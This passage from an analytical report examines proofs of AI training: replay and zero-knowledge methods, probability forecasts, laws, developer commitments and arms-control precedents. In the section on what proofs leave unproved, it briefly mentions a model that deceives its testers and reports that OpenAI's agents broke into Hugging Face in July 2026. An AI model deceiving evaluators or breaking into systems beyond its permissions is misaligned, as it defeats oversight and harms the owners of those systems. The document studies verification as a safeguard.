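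Replay is easier to demonstrate, because a verifier can regenerate the model's answers from recorded seeds and checkpoints. But both the answer generation and the training steps must then be deterministic, and developers often use different software for each.

#### Help from AI

AI systems could speed up the cryptographic engineering. Much of the work has clear tests: a programmer can check whether a gradient matches the GPU's to the last bit, and can time the prover. It is harder to test whether a proof program would accept a false claim. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* altered the values of the model's weights in the version of zkLLM it used for its software changes, and a proof still passed because the code did not tie those values to the claim. A programmer who tested only speed and proofs of true claims would have missed this flaw.

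Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, can catch such mistakes if the specification is right. At the May workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how cheaper formal verification could help eliminate vulnerabilities in software and hardware, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. AI could plausibly shorten the research by a year or more. It would do much less to shorten the installation of network taps, the training run or a developer's negotiations with an outside verifier. Training methods would also change more often if AI research sped up, and the verification tools would have to keep up.

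### Probabilities

The ranges below are judgements, informed by the estimates above but not calculated from them. They use the previous section's definitions of the 1-billion-weight milestone, frontier-scale success and full success.

| Demonstration | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run at 1 billion weights | 30–50% | 70–90% | 85–95% |
| Frontier-scale run | Under 1% | 3–8% | 12–30% |
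| Flagship release | Under 0.5% | 1–4% | 6–20% |

The small demonstration mainly needs someone to organise it, since the training is cheap and replay is good enough to check it. If a recognised evaluator agreed to choose the challenges and plant the errors, the range for 2027 should rise to 60–80 per cent. If nobody has tried by the end of 2027, the range for 2029 should fall to 50–70 per cent, because the most likely explanation would be a lack of interest.

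A frontier-scale demonstration requires a developer to change the software behind one of its most expensive projects and give an outsider the power to reject the result. The best early sign would be a training run for a model with 100 billion weights, spread over many servers, that an outside verifier can replay exactly. If that happened by the end of 2028, the probability range for 2029 should rise to 10–20 per cent. Fast deterministic software for tensor parallelism would also be encouraging, especially if Nvidia supported it. New chips with undocumented rounding would set back zero-knowledge proofs, and would also set back replay if the verifier could not obtain the same chips.

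A bit-exact proof of backpropagation for a million-weight model should appear by about the end of 2027 if the 36-month schedule is realistic. Such a proof would raise the probability range for frontier scale in 2032 to perhaps 18–35 per cent. Showing that the method cannot work would lower it to 8–20 per cent, a fairly modest drop because replay would remain available.

The first sign that a flagship could be verified would be an outside check of a reinforcement learning run, including the generated answers and their scores. If that has not happened by the end of 2028, even the low range given for 2029 is too high. A later sign would be a leading developer publishing its early commitments, which would be easier to notice because they have to appear in a public log. If none has done so by mid-2029, the chance of a flagship passing by the end of that year falls well below 1 per cent.

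## What adoption by a flagship developer would change

A developer could pass the acceptance test once as an experiment, for every new flagship, or because a law or treaty requires it. A legally required proof would be worth the most to outsiders, because the developer could not choose which runs to prove.

| Arrangement | What outsiders would learn | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
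| One-time demonstration | The training history of one model, and the real cost of the method | Pick an unusually clean run and never repeat the exercise |
| Routine practice | The training history of every flagship | Leave out models that it uses only internally, or stop when a run would fail |
| Rule for several developers | Whether each developer's declared runs meet the same standard | Train in secret, which only inspections or other outside evidence could reveal |

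If a developer routinely released its flagship models with proofs of training, a missing proof would be informative. After five models in a row with proofs, customers and regulators would ask why the sixth had none.

A rule would also set the definitions for how compute is counted. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, the model writes eight answers and the developer trains on one. A developer who counted the seven discarded answers would report 2.75 times as much compute for the same run as one who left them out.

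### What outsiders could rely on

A proven compute total for a current flagship would improve the curve that Epoch AI uses to infer compute from benchmark scores, and so improve the estimates for rivals that don't prove their own totals. It would hardly change the flagship developer's position under EU law, since its models are almost certainly above the compute threshold already.

Outsiders could also check a claim about data filtering. Suppose a developer says it used a small classifier to remove documents about biological weapons. It commits to the classifier and the filtered dataset, and a verifier at a sealed site runs the classifier on every document. Running a classifier with 100 million weights on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3×10^21 operations, or less than 0.01 per cent of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. This would cost roughly $6,500 at $3 an hour for an H100. Replaying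 a sample of the training steps would then show that nearly all the training used the filtered data.

Outside evaluators would be able to say exactly which model they had tested. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to checkpoints, source code and training data where their evaluations need it. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Its findings will apply to the checkpoints it studies, and readers will have to take OpenAI's word for how those relate to the released model. A proven chain of commitments would let readers check that relationship.

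Proofs of inference would extend verification to the replies customers receive. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could require a company to prove it serves only approved models, without the regulator seeing the weights or the hardware. For Llama 4 Maverick, proving the 300 replies in the acceptance test would cost about $2.40 at the earlier price, though proofs for a flagship would probably cost more. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy the system.

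Finally, a developer could show that a particular run stayed within an agreed limit. To show that the whole company did, it would also have to rule out undeclared training.

### What would remain unproved

A proof of training doesn't show that a model is safe, because a developer can follow its declared procedure exactly and still end up with a model that deceives its testers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A flawless proof of how OpenAI had trained the agents would not have stopped the break-in.

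A proof also does not show that the developer chose its data well. If the raw data contained 10,000 dangerous documents and the classifier caught 95 per cent of them, 500 would remain. All 500 would pass the verifier's check, because the verifier runs the same classifier. But if the developer keeps the committed dataset, the verifier can run a better classifier on it two years later and find documents that the first one missed.

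Compliance with a compute limit has a similar weakness. Shavit notes that researchers cannot yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the scale of its training, so a run could stay under the limit and still produce a dangerous model. People can also copy finished weights without leaving a trace, as he points out, and a proof of training does not show who has them.

### Laws that could use proofs

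The EU AI Act lets the Commission request documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. If a provider had committed to its training record before the run, that record would be much better evidence than a summary written in reply to the request.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, might create some pressure to adopt proofs of training. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and METR (2025) interprets this as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. If a leading developer routinely proved its training, the Commission could argue that the state of the art now includes such proofs. A reluctant signatory could answer that the code covers assessing and reducing risks, and that proving how a model was trained does neither.

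The closest thing the United States has to a national standard is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that the auditors will assess whether the companies' controls and detection systems work, and that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. An auditor could probably do that without checking any claims about training data or compute. But the accord covers controls during training as well as deployment, and an auditor could test those controls more easily against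 a record that the company could not rewrite.

Some states are moving toward compulsory audits. Illinois will require safety audits from 2028. California has passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Neither measure requires proof of training, but auditors could include replay in their work.

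Two bills in Congress go further than the accord. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. The American AI Security Act comes closer to needing a proof. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) information about a model's training before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension.

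That is a short time to check a frontier run. Replaying 3 per cent of a run like Llama 3.1 405B's in 30 days would take about 1,100 H100s. The agency would have more time if it replayed segments during training, but the bill would then have to give it access months before release.

Neither bill is certain to pass. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Republicans still hold the White House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for binding rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

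The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is part of a wider debate about how fast developers should advance. Suppose a rule allowed each flagship at most twice the training compute of the one before. A verifier would need a lower bound on the old model's compute, which a process proof can supply, and an upper bound on the new model's, which is much harder to establish. Companies that agreed on such a limit among themselves would also take a legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" development.

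### What developers have promised and what they stand to gain

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic does not promise to prove how it trains its models. Its verification work concerns inference. The company has built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. It now calls the project "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because it believes it can get the assurance it wants in several ways.

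Another goal in the roadmap is closer to what a proof of training needs. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development, partly to make sure that insiders, outside attackers or AI models have not manipulated training. Anthropic intends these records for its own use, but they will probably contain much of a training transcript. Publishing a Merkle root of them at regular intervals would take almost no extra work.

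Self-protection may be the strongest incentive for developers to adopt proofs of training. *AViD Workshop 2026* makes the same argument for verifiable inference, which helps developers detect tampering by insiders. The argument seems at least as strong for training, since a saboteur who poisons a run affects every copy of the model. A developer that wants this protection has to build most of the recording system anyway, so outside verification would then take less additional work.

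Developers also have legal reasons to hold back. A precise claim about training data is easier to disprove than a vague one. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts, so a company's lawyers may well prefer the vague claim. A committed dataset would also make it harder for a developer to deny in court that it had trained on a particular book.

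### Whether one adopter would set a standard

Much of the engineering has to happen only once. If one developer worked out the rounding rules for a new Nvidia chip, or wrote fast deterministic software for adding numbers across chips, and published the work, others could reuse it. Anthropic set a useful precedent by releasing the FlashProve code under an open licence.

A new organisation may soon be able to turn one company's practice into a standard. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies want to create a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. A verification method that already worked on a flagship model would be an obvious candidate for such a standard.

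But companies that write their own standard have an incentive to choose a test they can already pass, such as publishing a hash of the final weights, and may also choose one that smaller rivals cannot afford. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, that warns of capture and "regulatory moats". The slowdown from verification grows with the size of a training run, but the cost of preparing the software does not, so that cost would burden small developers most.

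#### Confidential audits are cheaper

An audit team of ten specialists, each paid $300,000 a year, would cost $3 million a year. For a $100 million training run, the single-digit percentage slowdown that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate would cost from $1 million to just under $10 million, and replaying 3,000 of 100,000 steps would add $3 million. The audit team could also interview staff, examine security and ask about models that never appear in the training record. A customer or regulator who trusts the auditors would usually get more from the audit.

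An audit is weak because the auditors mostly see what the developer gives them. Unless the developer committed to the training record in advance, they cannot easily tell the original from a version edited later. Early commitments would solve this for very little money, and auditors who already have the checkpoints and data could replay a few hundred segments themselves. An audit that included enough replay could pass the acceptance test.

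A foreign government has little reason to believe an audit by a firm that the developer hired. If the developer provided zero-knowledge proofs, the government could check them itself, although it would still need evidence about undeclared training.

#### One compliant firm says little about its rivals

If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking a limit, the chance that at least one breaks it is 41 per cent. If one of them proves conclusively that it has complied, the chance falls only to 34 per cent. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the developer that volunteers is likely to be the one that posed the least risk.

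Even if only one developer adopted proof of training, its rivals would find it harder to claim that verification is impossible. Customers might also become suspicious of developers that offered no proof, though those developers could plausibly cite the expense or the need for secrecy. It might work better for a developer to promise to provide proofs of its training runs once two named competitors do the same. Shavit cites a similar bargain between states, the START treaties, under which Russia let Americans inspect its missiles in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

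The objection is correct, though, for a limit on the whole industry. One firm's proofs can make such a limit easier to write and enforce, but they cannot replace it.

#### A narrow proof may pass for a broad assurance

People already struggle to tell what simpler proofs cover. Businesses may hear that FlashProve identifies the model behind a reply, but Ticong points out that FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. The phrase "proof of training" could lead to a bigger misunderstanding, since a customer could easily think it means someone approved the training.

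A regulator could require developers to publish the exact claim and list what it leaves out, and forbid them to call a model "verified" without saying what the verifier checked. This would help professional buyers and journalists more than ordinary users, who are unlikely to read the claim or the list. The risk of misleading people is greatest with a one-time demonstration, because the developer controls the publicity and may never have to explain a failure.

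### Whether verification has to come before agreement

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that states have historically relied on technical verification when jointly regulating technologies with serious side effects, and that agreements without it are "declaratory". The history of arms control only partly supports this argument.

The best example in their favour is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, new ways to verify missiles made more agreements realistic late in the Cold War and eventually made this one possible.

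Much of the verification for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came after the treaty itself. The treaty took effect in 1970, and states then negotiated the detailed inspection rules. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, states approved stronger inspection powers in 1997.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has included inspections since it took effect in 1997. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared. Yet Syria used chemical weapons after it joined, which shows how much inspectors can miss when they rely on states' declarations.

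States signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any means of verifying it, and the Soviet Union then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. Agreement is therefore possible without verification, but considerably risky for the states that sign. For AI, governments could agree on a limit first and phase in the checks, provided that nobody relied heavily on the limit in the meantime.

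The talks between the United States and China have not reached the stage where this matters. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither measure depends on a proof of training. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit later that month, Xi Jinping called for coordination on safety, while Donald Trump opposed any global regulation that could restrain the technology.

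Bessent also said that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* mentions no way to check this. A proof of training could not verify it, because the agreement is about how armed forces use a model.

Proof of training has a more promising use in chip exports. Shavit suggested in 2023 that the United States might be able to relax its export controls if the two governments agreed on permitted uses for restricted chips and could verify compliance. A Chinese developer would then have a commercial reason to prove its training. But in November 2026 the United States tightened those controls, including on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence,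 so access to American chips may be a weaker incentive than it was in 2023.
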